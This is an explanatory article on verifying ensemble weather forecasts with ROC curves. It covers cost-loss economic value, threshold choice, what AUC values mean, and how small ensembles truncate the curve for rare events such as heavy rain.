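*Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (Richardson, 2000) plots *V* against α in a graph called the potential economic value curve. Each vote threshold has its own curve, and the ensemble's curve follows the highest of these at each α, because each user can choose the threshold that gives them the most value. The value is called "potential" because a user who chooses a worse threshold gets less. In Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, the event is unusually warm air over Europe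 six days ahead. A user with α = 0.1 gains 40% of the value of a perfect forecast by acting when the probability is 10% or more, but gains nothing by waiting until it passes 50%.

A single yes-or-no forecast has one such curve, which is positive only for users whose α lies between the frequency of the event on days without a warning and the forecast's precision. If the five-member ensemble issued only its majority decision, that range would run from 5/78 to 15/22, or 0.06 to 0.68. With all the votes, it runs from 0.02 to 0.86. Richardson found a similar effect in ECMWF's forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain five days ahead. The unaltered control run had value only for users with α between about 0.2 and 0.6, while the ensemble was worth more to every user and helped many whom the control could not. Some of this advantage again comes from the extra thresholds. Palmer and Richardson note that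 a single forecast improves when its past errors are used to convert it into probabilities, although the ensemble stays ahead in the medium range.

### The largest *H* − *F* and the top-left corner

Many researchers choose a threshold without considering costs. The most common method is to take the point with the largest *H* − *F*, which is the point highest above the diagonal. Meteorologists call *H* − *F* the Peirce skill score, the Hanssen and Kuipers discriminant or the true skill statistic; in medicine it is the Youden index. In the example, it is 0.29 at five votes, 0.51 at four, 0.66 at three, 0.71 at two and 0.58 at one.

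On a smooth curve, *H* − *F* is largest where the slope is 1. *A Note On the Maximum Peirce Skill Score* (Manzato, 2007) shows that the chance of the event given the forecast value at that point equals the base rate. The required slope is 1 when α = π, so maximizing *H* − *F* is right for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?* (2019) proves that a calibrated forecast must have its largest *H* − *F* at a probability threshold equal to the base rate. Meeting this condition does not guarantee calibration. The example ensemble meets it, since two votes is the first share above 0.2, but its vote shares are not calibrated.

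Maximizing *H* − *F* counts one miss as equal to (1 − π)/π false alarms. That ratio is 4 in the example and 54 for Finley's tornado forecasts, which covered 51 tornadoes and 2,752 non-events. This is why CAWCR warns that the score gives too much weight to the hit rate when events are rare. A ratio of 54 may be reasonable for tornadoes, and CAWCR itself accepts deliberate over-warning where a miss is serious, as with fog at airports. But this ratio is calculated only from how rare tornadoes are, not from the damage that misses and false alarms cause.

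In *The ROC Curve and the Area under It as Performance Measures*, Marzban (2004) objects that choosing a slope of 1 assumes events and non-events are equally common, and recommends a slope of (1 − π)/π instead. This slope corrects for the base rate but still assumes that a miss and a false alarm do equal harm (α = 0.5). In the example, the recommended slope is 4, which makes warning at three votes and warning at four votes tie, with 12 errors each.

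Another rule chooses the point nearest the top-left corner, where a perfect forecast would be. It also picks two votes here, but its justification is weaker. On a smooth curve, the slope at the nearest point is *F*/(1 − *H*), so the weight the rule implicitly gives a miss depends on the shape of the curve. Improving the model could change that weight even if the consequences of errors for the user stayed the same.

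Two votes is in fact the best threshold for anyone with α between 0.06 and 0.27. Outside that range it can be worse than having no forecast. The table compares each user's best threshold with two votes:

| α | Best threshold | Value there | Value at two votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.3875 | 0.3375 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.7125 | 0.7125 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.325 | −0.225 |

With *C* = 3 and *L* = 5, the last user would spend 109 by acting at two votes and 100 by ignoring the ensemble. Manzato recommends the largest *H* − *F* as a measure of a forecast's skill, but uses a simple cost model to show that the point where it occurs is not best for every user.

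### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's assumptions are easy to relax. Acting rarely prevents the whole loss, but Richardson shows that the results still hold if α becomes the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that action can prevent. If acting in the example prevented only half of the loss of 5, α would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and the best threshold from two votes to three. Another assumption is that the user cares only about the long-run average. A user whom a single loss could ruin will want to act at lower probabilities, and Richardson handles this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for that user.

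Decisions made over time are harder to handle. Richardson's results require the consequences to stay the same from one occasion to the next, and the model treats each decision separately. In practice, one decision can affect the next. A town that evacuated yesterday is already empty today, and a user who receives a new forecast every morning can often wait a day, which is not one of the model's two actions.

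Repeated false alarms break the same assumption. People who have sat through several may ignore the next warning, so it protects less. At two votes, 15 of the example's 33 warnings are false, and the expense of 43 includes only the wasted action for each. A crude fix is to add a fixed charge for each false alarm. If that charge is 0.5, half the cost of acting, the total expense is the same at three votes as at two, and with a higher charge it is lower at three. The real damage probably depends on how many false alarms came recently and how the forecaster explained them, which a fixed charge cannot capture.

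### Thresholds chosen with hindsight

The example uses the same 100 days to choose the threshold and to calculate the savings. This overstates the savings, because the chosen threshold did best on those days partly by luck. The event followed 3 of the 11 days with two votes. If it had followed only 2, the frequency would have been 0.18, and the user with α = 0.2 would have done better with a threshold of three votes.

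Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 44,503 people from 100 studies, treated them as a whole population, and drew 1,000 samples at each of four sizes, from 100 people to 1,000. In each sample they picked the cutoff with the largest *H* − *F*. The chosen cutoffs often differed from the best one for the population, and the hit rate looked better than it was, especially in small samples. An earlier study they cite, of a postnatal depression scale, found that the hit rate was overstated by 7 percentage points in samples of 100 people and by 1 point in samples of 1,000. Its chosen cutoffs ranged from 5 to 17 in the smaller samples and from 8 to 13 in the larger ones. Small samples are normal in this field, and a review of 172 studies found a median of about 20 cases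 of depression, as many as there are event days in the example.

The usual protection, as with merged vote counts, is to choose the threshold on one set of occasions and score the forecasts on another. If the forecaster's probabilities are calibrated, a better option is to set the threshold at α, which comes from the user's costs rather than a search over past outcomes. The calibration still has to come from past data, so the forecasts should be scored on later occasions.

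## What does the area measure, and what do 0.5 and 1 mean?

The best vote threshold differs from user to user, so judging an ensemble at a single threshold would suit only some of them. The AUC covers every threshold, and for the five-member ensemble it is 0.910. There are two ways to calculate it, and the second shows what it means.

### Adding up the strips

The points on the curve divide the area below it into vertical strips, one for each vote count. A strip has a sloping top, so its area is its width times the average of its two heights. For an ensemble of *M* members,

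$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{v=0}^{M} (F_v - F_{v+1})\,\frac{H_v + H_{v+1}}{2}$$

where $H_{M+1}$ and $F_{M+1}$ are 0, because no day can have more than *M* votes. In the example:

| Votes | Width of strip | Average height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0125 | 0.150 | 0.0019 |
| 4 | 0.0250 | 0.425 | 0.0106 |
| 3 | 0.0500 | 0.650 | 0.0325 |
| 2 | 0.1000 | 0.825 | 0.0825 |
| 1 | 0.1875 | 0.925 | 0.1734 |
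| 0 | 0.6250 | 0.975 | 0.6094 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.9103 |

Because the widths add up to 1, the AUC is also the average hit rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 1. The area is called a trapezoidal AUC when straight lines connect the points, to distinguish it from the area under a smooth curve fitted to them.

A yes-or-no forecast has only one ROC point, so the formula simplifies to (1 + *H* − *F*)/2. Using only the ensemble's majority decision would give an AUC of (1 + 0.75 − 0.0875)/2 = 0.831.

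### Comparing days in pairs

The second calculation compares the votes on each event day in the record with the votes on each non-event day, and doesn't need the curve. A pair scores 1 if the event day has more votes and 0 if it has fewer. A tie scores one half, because anyone using the votes to pick out the event day would have to guess. With 20 event days and 80 non-event days, there are 1,600 pairs.

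| Votes on event day | Event days | Non-event days with fewer votes | Non-event days with the same | Score per event day | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 79 | 1 | 79.5 | 477 |
| 4 | 5 | 77 | 2 | 78 | 390 |
| 3 | 4 | 73 | 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 2 | 3 | 65 | 8 | 69 | 207 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 15 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 20 | | | | 1,456.5 |

The event days win 1,396 pairs, tie 121 and lose 83. Their score is 1,456.5 out of 1,600, which is 0.910 again.

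The two results agree because each strip under the curve is itself a tally of pairs. The strip for two votes is 0.10 wide because 8 of the 80 non-event days had exactly two votes. Its average height, 0.825, is the share of event days with more than two votes (0.75) plus half the share with exactly two (0.075). Multiplying them gives the part of the score that comes from pairs in which the non-event day had two votes. The six strips together cover all the non-event days. If $V_1$ is the vote count on a randomly chosen event day and $V_0$ the count on a randomly chosen non-event day, then

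$$\text{AUC} = P(V_1 > V_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(V_1 = V_0)$$

ECMWF's *Verification methodology*, which covers sub-seasonal forecasts from several centres, explains the area as a count of such pairs. The pairs can also consist of periods other than days. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026), the event is the onset of the monsoon within a particular period, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen period with an onset had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen period without one. The two periods may come from different forecasts.

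### The same number in psychology and statistics

Psychologists knew the pairwise result before forecasters did. In a two-alternative forced choice test, an observer is given two stimuli, one pure noise and the other noise plus a signal, and has to pick the one with the signal. David Green and John Swets showed that the chance of picking correctly equals the area under the observer's ROC curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, applied this result to radiology, where readers normally judge one image at a time. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans make 2,958 pairs. Counting ties as half, the abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,642 pairs. That is a fraction of 0.893, which exactly equals the trapezoidal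 area. The proof makes no assumption about how the ratings are distributed, so it also holds for votes from an ensemble of any quality.

In statistics, the same count is the basis of the Mann-Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. The test's statistic, *U*, is the pair score, 1,456.5 in the example. Mason and Graham (2002) set out the identity for forecasters, in a survey of medical and psychological work that atmospheric scientists seemed largely unaware of. (This is Simon Mason, not the Ian Mason who introduced ROC curves to meteorology.) With $n_1$ event days and $n_0$ non-event days,

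$$\text{AUC} = \frac{U}{n_1 n_0}, \qquad U = R - \frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2}$$

where *R* comes from ranking all the days from fewest votes to most, giving tied days their average rank, and adding up the ranks of the event days. This saves comparing every pair. In the example *R* is 1,666.5. Subtracting 210, the lowest total that 20 days could have, leaves 1,456.5. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) describes *U* as the rank sum itself and omits the subtraction. Anyone who followed that description here would get an impossible AUC of 1.04.

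Mason and Weigel (2009), in *A Generic Forecast Verification Framework for Administrative Purposes*, propose the pair score to answer officials and members of the public who ask how often the forecasts are right. They test it on a nine-member ensemble that predicted, each August from 1960 to 1999, whether a region of the Pacific used to monitor El Niño would be warmer than 27 °C the following January. When the ensemble's average temperature was reduced to a yes or a no, it picked out the warm year in 93% of pairs. The score rose to 95% with four warning levels instead of two, and to almost 99% with the temperature itself. (The members' votes scored 98%.) The ensemble was the same throughout, and the score rose because a finer scale produces fewer ties.

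### The ROC skill score

Many forecast centres prefer a scale on which a useless forecast scores zero. The ROC skill score is

$$\text{ROC skill score} = 2 \times \text{AUC} - 1$$

and comes to 0.82 in the example. It is the share of pairs won minus the share lost, (1,396 − 83)/1,600, and twice the net area between the curve and the diagonal. ECMWF maps it for seasonal forecasts on a scale from −1 to 1. Elsewhere the same quantity has other names. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) calls it the Gini coefficient, and Gneiting and Vogel, in slides with Eva-Maria Walz, relate the AUC to it under the name Somers' *D*.

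For a yes-or-no forecast, 2 × AUC − 1 equals *H* − *F*, the Peirce skill score from the previous section. A skill score of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of 0.75, so readers of a map or table need to know which of the two it shows.

### An area of 0.5 or less

An area of 0.5 means the vote counts rank event days above non-event days no better than chance. An ensemble with the same number of votes every day scores exactly 0.5 because every pair is a tie. An ensemble that votes at random scores 0.5 on average, although the score in any one sample will probably be a little higher or lower.

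ECMWF's explanation of its charts describes an area of 0.5 as "no skill with as many Hits as False Alarms". This is true of the hit and false alarm rates, but usually not of the number of hits and false alarms. In the example, warning on a random 50 of the 100 days would be expected to produce 10 hits and 40 false alarms. Finley's tornado forecasts also had far more false alarms than hits, yet their AUC is 0.76.

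An informative forecast can also score 0.5 if its curve crosses the diagonal. Suppose all five members vote yes on 10 of the 20 event days and none do on the other 10, while every non-event day gets two votes. Half the pairs are wins and half are losses, so the AUC is 0.5. Yet anyone who knew the pattern could identify every event day, because only non-event days get two votes. The area doesn't reflect this because it is calculated as if more votes always meant a higher chance of the event.

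Real ensembles are unlikely to show such a neat pattern, but a milder version arises whenever forecasts vary more before events than before non-events, or the reverse. Marzban shows that if the forecast values follow normal distributions with unequal spreads, the curve crosses the diagonal exactly once between its corners, though the crossing may be too close to a corner to see. If the spreads are 1 for non-events and 1.5 for events, the crossing is at a false alarm rate of 0.84 when the means are 0.5 apart and 0.999 when they are 1.5 apart. Gneiting and Vogel extend the result to other pairs of distributions that share a shape but differ in spread. An area near 0.5 is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a system without looking at its curve.

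An AUC below 0.5 means that non-event days tend to draw more votes than event days. Reversing the rule, so that a warning goes out when few members vote yes, would turn an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7. In a large sample, an AUC far below 0.5 may come from a mistake in the data, such as swapped labels. In a small sample it may be chance, so a forecaster who reverses the rule should test it on new occasions.

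### An area of 1

An AUC of 1 means every event day received more votes than every non-event day. At some vote threshold, the ensemble then predicts all the events without a false alarm, and the curve runs up the left edge of the graph and along the top.

If all members predict the event correctly in all years, which the Met Office describes as the perfect case, the area is 1, but an area of 1 requires much less. Suppose that one of 50 members predicts the event before each occurrence and none do at other times. The area is still 1, although 49 members miss each event. A user who knows this record can warn whenever one member predicts the event and never be wrong. But a user who treats the share of members predicting the event as its probability sees a 2% chance before every event, and one who waits for two members to predict it never receives a warning.

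Mason and Weigel make the same point about forecasts of an amount. If the event is a temperature above 27.0 °C and the forecast is 26.5 °C for the warm year and 26.0 °C for the cool one, the pair counts as correct even though both forecasts are below the threshold. They advise telling the public that a good score does not mean the forecasts can be taken at face value.

### What 0.91 does not mean

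The AUC in the example is 0.91, but no vote threshold gets more than 88 of the 100 days right, so the AUC is not the share of forecasts that are right. It is also different from precision, the chance that a warning is right, which is 0.55 at a threshold of two votes, 0.68 at three and 0.86 at five.

*Use of ROC curves in clinical and experimental studies*, a medical review, makes the first mistake when it explains an AUC of 0.7 as a 70% likelihood of classifying a case correctly. The AUC describes comparisons between two days, where exactly one had the event and the task is to identify which. A forecaster looking at tomorrow's votes has no second day for comparison and no guarantee that the event will occur.

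For a yes-or-no forecast, the AUC is (1 + *H* − *F*)/2, the average of the share of events caught and the share of non-events that had no warning. This equals the percentage correct when events and non-events are equally common, which is the one situation in which the review's reading works. Tornadoes are much rarer, so always forecasting "no tornado" gets a higher percentage correct than Finley's forecasts, but its AUC is only 0.5 against their 0.76.

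Even the pairwise reading needs some care when there are many ties, because half of them count as correct. Finley's forecasts rank the tornado day higher in only 53% of pairs and are tied in another 45%. Mason and Weigel's statement that the forecasts successfully discriminated tornado days from others over three quarters of the time includes half of those ties.

### Why good systems look alike

Marzban asks why AUC values are so often close to 1. For example, a neural network's forecasts of cloud ceiling and visibility differed in other measures of quality, but all had AUCs between 0.990 and 0.996.

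To find out whether such values reflect extraordinary forecasts or a property of the area, Marzban works through five idealized models. Each assumes a simple shape for the distribution of forecast values before events and before non-events. The most realistic of the three for forecasts without fixed limits uses normal distributions. If *d* is the distance between their means and $w_0$ and $w_1$ are their standard deviations, then

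$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{w_0^2 + w_1^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With both standard deviations equal to 1, the formula gives:

| Distance *d* | AUC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.2% |

Increasing the distance between the means from 0 to 1 adds 0.26 to the area, while increasing it from 3 to 4 adds only about 0.015. Narrowing the distributions has the same effect as moving the means apart, because the area depends only on the ratio in the formula. Marzban concludes that the AUC distinguishes good systems from bad ones but hardly distinguishes between good ones.

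The area also levels off near 1 when the distributions are uniform or triangular. Its shortfall from 1 shrinks with the square of the remaining overlap for uniform distributions and with the fourth power for triangular ones, which makes the triangular plateau broader. In a model where probability forecasts always spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, the area cannot exceed 0.83, so it never reaches the plateau. Marzban offers these results as qualitative guidance because real forecasts rarely follow such simple distributions.

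The flattening is partly an effect of the scale. Between *d* = 3 and *d* = 4 the area barely rises, but the share of wrongly ranked pairs falls to about a seventh of its earlier value. A developer comparing two good systems may learn more from 1 − AUC than from the AUC. Marzban also notes that the area's standard error shrinks towards zero as the area approaches 1, so a small difference there can still be real. Whether that difference matters to users depends on the thresholds they use and how serious errors are for them.

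### Words for areas

Many authors translate the number into a word. Gneiting and Vogel proposed these labels in the 2018 version of their paper:

| Label | AUC |
|---|---|
| abysmal | 0.50 or less |
| weak | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| moderate | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| substantial | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| strong | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| very strong | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| nearly perfect | above 0.99 |

The labels were meant to describe a forecast's potential, and the journal version omits them. The lowest label groups useless forecasts with reversed ones, although a forecast with an area of 0.05 contains far more information than one with an area of 0.5.

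The boundaries at 0.75 and 0.85 have no mathematical basis, and other scales use different ones. An AUC of 0.72 is "moderate" in this table and "poor" in the medical review. On the Met Office's seasonal maps it falls in the yellow class, the lowest of three that indicate relatively good skill. A lower standard is reasonable for seasonal forecasts because the weather months ahead is hard to predict. The same forecasts can also get different labels depending on how they are reported. The five-member ensemble is "strong" when all its votes are reported but only "substantial" when just the majority decision is.

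Such boundaries may also affect what researchers publish. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (2023) collected 306,888 AUC values from research abstracts. Removing confidence limits left about 214,000 estimates, with clear excesses just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. There is no reason for forecast quality to cluster at round numbers, so some researchers probably adjusted their analyses until the area passed a boundary, or were more willing to report it when it did.

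Comparing a forecast's AUC with that of a simple alternative is more useful than giving it a label. During the 2014 monsoon season, ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of whether it would rain in the West Sahel within 24 hours had an AUC of 0.77, which counts as "substantial" in the table above. A forecast based only on the region's past climate reached 0.71, according to slides by Gneiting, Vogel and Walz.

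## What happens when the event is rare and the ensemble is small?

For 19 of the 20 events, at least one member of the five-member ensemble forecast the event. When the event is rarer, such as 50 mm of rain in a day, often no member forecasts it, even in a 50-member ensemble. All the occasions when no member forecasts the event share the lowest possible forecast, so the number of members forecasting it cannot rank them.

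### Occasions without a vote

Both the hit rate and the false alarm rate shrink as the event threshold rises. *Extremal Dependence Indices* (2011) shows both rates falling towards zero for single forecasts of increasingly heavy six-hour rainfall at the Eskdalemuir observatory. The same happens with an ensemble, because fewer members reach a higher threshold. On the graph, the points for one vote, two votes and so on bunch near (0, 0), and a long straight line runs from the one-vote point to (1, 1). Ben Bouallègue and Richardson remark that part of the curve seems to be missing.

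Suppose a 50-member ensemble covers 10,000 occasions with 100 events, a base rate of 1%. At least one member forecasts the event on 60 of the occasions when it occurs and on 297 of the 9,900 when it does not, so the ROC point for a threshold of one member is (0.03, 0.60). No member forecasts the event on the remaining 9,643 occasions, but it occurs on 40 of them, or about 0.4%.

Those 40 events put a ceiling on the trapezoidal AUC. When the AUC is calculated from pairs, an event with no votes can never win. At best it ties with a non-event and scores one half. If $H_1$ is the hit rate at a threshold of one vote, a share $H_1$ of the events can score up to 1 and the others up to ½, so

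$$\text{AUC} \le H_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-H_1) = \frac{1+H_1}{2}$$

With $H_1$ = 0.6, the area cannot exceed 0.8, even if the ensemble ranks every occasion with a vote perfectly.

The exact limit is a little lower, because non-events that got votes rank above events that got none. Subtracting $F_1(1-H_1)/2$ for those pairs gives 0.794. Using only the one-vote threshold would give a curve with a single point and an area of (1 + 0.60 − 0.03)/2 = 0.785, so the other 49 vote thresholds can add at most 0.009 in total. For a rare event, the trapezoidal AUC mostly depends on how often at least one member predicted the event before it happened.

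An ensemble can look useless because its maximum possible area is low. *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024), a study of statistical corrections to rain forecasts, found that the raw ensemble was indistinguishable from a random guess at predicting more than 20 mm. Truncation may have contributed. If at least one member exceeded 20 mm before only one event in ten, the area could not exceed 0.55. The members might still have predicted 15 mm before the wet days and 2 mm before the others, but counting the members above 20 mm ignores that difference.

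### How much of the curve is missing

Ben Bouallègue and Richardson give a rule of thumb for an ensemble of *M* members. If the votes are nearly calibrated, about half of the curve is missing when the base rate is 1/*M*, which is 2% for 50 members.

The rule follows because the slope at any point on the curve is the odds of the event there divided by the base-rate odds, a relationship that Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also use. If the votes are calibrated, a single vote means a probability of 1/*M*, and the observed points end roughly where the slope corresponds to that probability. When the base rate is also 1/*M*, the two odds are equal and the slope there is 1. A curve symmetric about the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0) has a slope of 1 exactly halfway along, so in this case its upper right half, where the slope is below 1, has no observed points.

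This half covers much more than half the width of the graph. In the previous section's model, with two normal distributions of equal spread whose means are 2 standard deviations apart, the full area is 0.921 at every base rate. The table shows where the points end for a calibrated 50-member ensemble, and the area if a straight line replaces the rest of the curve. The calculation assumes that the observed points follow the smooth curve closely up to the last point.

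| Base rate | Slope where the points end | *F* there | *H* there | Trapezoidal AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.917 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.881 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.845 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 0.006 | 0.31 | 0.650 |

The underlying signal separates events from non-events equally well in every row. Only the rarity of the event changes, and as the event becomes rarer, the area drops from "strong" to the border between "weak" and "moderate" on the scale in the previous section.

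Showing even half the curve for an event with a base rate of 0.1% would take about 1,000 members. Fahad and Singh (2026) note in *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* that many operational systems for forecasting several weeks ahead run only a handful of members at a time, and that even the largest ensembles are too small to resolve the probabilities of rare local events. The archive they used has four members per start date. By the rule of thumb, half of a four-member curve is missing even for an event with a base rate of 25%.

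The rule fails if the votes are poorly calibrated. For the five-member ensemble, the base rate is exactly 1/5, but the one-vote point is (0.375, 0.95), well past the halfway mark, because the members predict the event too often. An ensemble that predicts the event too rarely loses more of the curve than the rule suggests.

### Extending the curve with two normal distributions

One remedy is to fit a smooth curve to the observed points and let it continue to the corner. The usual choice is the binormal model, which assumes that some underlying forecast strength follows one normal distribution before events and another before non-events. Let the means be $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$. A warning goes out when the strength exceeds a threshold *t*, so

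$$F = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_0 - t}{\sigma_0}\right), \qquad H = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - t}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

Solving the first equation for *t* and substituting it into the second gives

$$H = \Phi\big(a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(F)\big), \qquad a = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_1}, \quad b = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. In the same notation, the previous section's formula for the area with two normal distributions gives the binormal AUC:

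$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}\right)$$

To find *a* and *b*, the analyst can apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to both rates at every observed point. If the model is right, the transformed points lie on a straight line with intercept *a* and slope *b*. For the five-member ensemble, a least-squares line through the five points gives *a* = 2.16, *b* = 1.15 and an area of 0.92. The trapezoidal AUC was 0.91, so the fit changes the area little when the points already cover most of the curve.

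Fitting a binormal curve greatly changes the area for the 50-member example with its one-vote point at (0.03, 0.60). The trapezoidal AUC is at most 0.794, whereas a binormal curve through the same point has an area of 0.92, 0.93 or 0.95 if *b* is 0.8, 1 or 1.2. All the data lie in the leftmost 3% of the graph, so a small error in *b* affects the whole curve to the right of them. The fitted area applies only if a forecaster could rank the occasions without votes as well as the normal distributions imply, which nobody has observed.

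Another weakness, which Gneiting and Vogel point out, is that the binormal curve is concave only if *b* = 1. Otherwise it crosses the diagonal, as in Marzban's examples. If forecasts vary more before events than before non-events, *b* is below 1 and the curve dips below the diagonal near (1, 1). For a rare event, this dip is in the part of the curve that the model has extrapolated. If *b* is above 1, the dip is near (0, 0), and in the five-member fit it lies at a false alarm rate of practically zero.

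As an alternative, Gneiting and Vogel propose curves from the beta family, a flexible set of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. The hit rate at *F* is the share of a beta distribution that lies below *F*. If the distribution has parameters γ and δ, the area under the curve is δ/(γ + δ), and the curve is concave when γ is at most 1 and γ + δ is at least 2. Concave curves therefore don't need the symmetric shape that they all have in the binormal model.

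Gneiting and Vogel fitted both models to 5,449 ECMWF forecasts of rain in the West Sahel. The best binormal curve has *b* = 1.22 and is not concave. Forcing *b* to 1 makes it concave but increases its distance from the observed curve from 0.008 to 0.031. The best beta curve is concave without this constraint and is closer than either, at 0.006. The three fits give areas of 0.763, 0.758 and 0.765, so the choice of model hardly affects the AUC here. The event was any rain within 24 hours, which is common enough that little of the curve should be missing. The choice could matter much more when the curve is truncated, but Ben Bouallègue and Richardson did not test the beta family on rare events.

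### Five experiments with heavy rain

In a 2022 article in *Weather and Forecasting*, Ben Bouallègue and Richardson tested the trapezoidal and binormal areas on ECMWF's 50-member rain forecasts. They compared measurements from weather stations around the world with the forecasts at the nearest grid point, from September 2019 to August 2020. The event was more than 50 mm of rain in 24 hours, with a base rate of about 1%.

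In one of their comparisons, counting the members that exceeded 20 mm gave a larger trapezoidal AUC for the 50 mm event than the more obvious method of counting the members that exceeded 50 mm. This happened because far fewer occasions had no votes at the lower threshold. The binormal AUC was slightly larger for the 50 mm votes. Those votes may therefore contain a little more information about the extreme event, but a user who has only the vote count might do better with the lower threshold.

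The first four experiments changed one aspect of the forecasts at a time:

| Change | Trapezoidal AUC | Binormal AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting 1 day ahead instead of 5 | +4.8% | +4.2% |
| Adding sub-grid spread to the 50 members | +4.5% | none |
| Adding sub-grid spread with 100 draws | +7.9% | none |
| Starting from 50 raw members instead of 10 | +7.4% | +1.5% |

The first row is the benchmark because a forecast for tomorrow is clearly better than one for five days ahead. With the shorter lead time, both areas rise by similar amounts, the points move towards the top left corner, and nearly all users gain economic value.

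The second experiment dealt with a mismatch of scale. The model predicts rain for a whole grid box, while a gauge measures it at one spot, where it can be much heavier. To allow for this, Ben Bouallègue and Richardson added a random amount to each member's forecast, drawn from a distribution that depended only on the rain that member had predicted. The step therefore added no information about the weather on a particular day, but it widened the ensemble, and more members exceeded 50 mm.

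The correction raised the trapezoidal AUC by 4.5%, almost as much as shortening the lead time by four days. But the old and new points lay on the same underlying curve, with the new ones extending a little further along it, and the binormal AUC was unchanged to two decimal places. The correction was still worthwhile because it improved calibration and gave more value to users with a cost-loss ratio of 2% or less. However, a developer who saw only the 4.5% increase could wrongly conclude that the forecast had become better at predicting where heavy rain would fall.

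In the third experiment, each of the 50 members received two random amounts instead of one, which made 100 votes. The weather model had not run again and the random amounts had the same distribution, yet the gain in trapezoidal AUC over the raw ensemble grew from 4.5% to 7.9%. The main change on the graph was one extra point closer to the top right corner, and the binormal AUC again stayed the same. Finer probability steps can thus raise the trapezoidal AUC more than a real improvement in the forecast does.

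In the fourth experiment, Ben Bouallègue and Richardson tested what additional runs of the weather model contribute. They compared 10 raw members with five random draws each to 50 raw members with one draw each, so both versions had 50 votes. The version with 50 raw members had a 7.4% larger trapezoidal AUC but only a 1.5% larger binormal AUC. For comparison, they calculated a theoretical improvement of 7.3% in the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the whole forecast distribution is from the observed amount and so reflects both calibration and discrimination.

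Matching the number of votes probably did not remove all of the truncation. Five draws based on the same member tend to stay near the amount it predicted. If none of the 10 raw members comes near 50 mm, all 50 draws are likely to fall short too. An ensemble of 50 raw members is more likely to include a few that reach 50 mm. The 1.5% is therefore a better guide to the gain in information than the 7.4%, though it depends on the binormal fit.

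The 1.5% is also evidence that the binormal AUC only approximates the discrimination of an unlimited ensemble, although it is commonly read as exactly that. If the two were equal, 10 and 50 members from the same system would have the same binormal AUC. The fit can repair the truncation of the curve caused by a small ensemble, but not the extra noise in its vote counts. Two occasions with the same true risk may get quite different counts, which makes the ranking less accurate even where the curve has many points.

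Fahad and Singh also had to compare ensembles of unequal size when they used a machine-learning model to turn four members into 90. With all 90, their rain forecasts beat the original four by 32.2% on the continuous ranked probability score. With only four of the generated members, the advantage fell to 22.0%. They caution that even the matched comparison may not be perfectly fair, because the effect of a small ensemble on the score depends on how widely its members spread.

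### Ranking the occasions without votes

The fifth experiment used information that the vote count discards. An ensemble with members around 30 mm and one whose members are all dry both cast no votes for 50 mm, but heavy rain is clearly more likely in the first case. Casati and colleagues (2008), in *Forecast verification: current status and future directions*, had suggested splitting the lowest probability category for rare events. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson did so with the ensemble mean, the average rainfall over all members:

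1. Count the members above 50 mm. If there are any, use the vote share as usual.
2. If there are none, compare the ensemble mean with *K* = 13 secondary thresholds between 0.1 and 15 mm, and let *k* be the number it exceeds.
3. Replace the forecast probability of 0 with *k*/(*M*(*K* + 1)).

Suppose no member reaches 50 mm and the ensemble mean is 6.5 mm. This exceeds nine of the thresholds, so the occasion gets a probability of 9/(50 × 14), or 1.3%. The largest value the formula can give is 1.9%, just below the 2% assigned when one member reaches 50 mm. The ensemble mean therefore affects the order only among occasions when no member reaches 50 mm. The ROC curve depends only on how the occasions are ordered, and the values should not be treated as calibrated probabilities.

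The new points continued the old curve towards the top right corner. The trapezoidal AUC became almost identical to the binormal AUC, and very close to the value that the binormal model had extrapolated from the raw votes. In this case, the ensemble already contained the information needed to reach the missing part of the curve. The result supports the binormal fit for heavy rain, but does not guarantee that the fit will work for other variables or for much rarer events.

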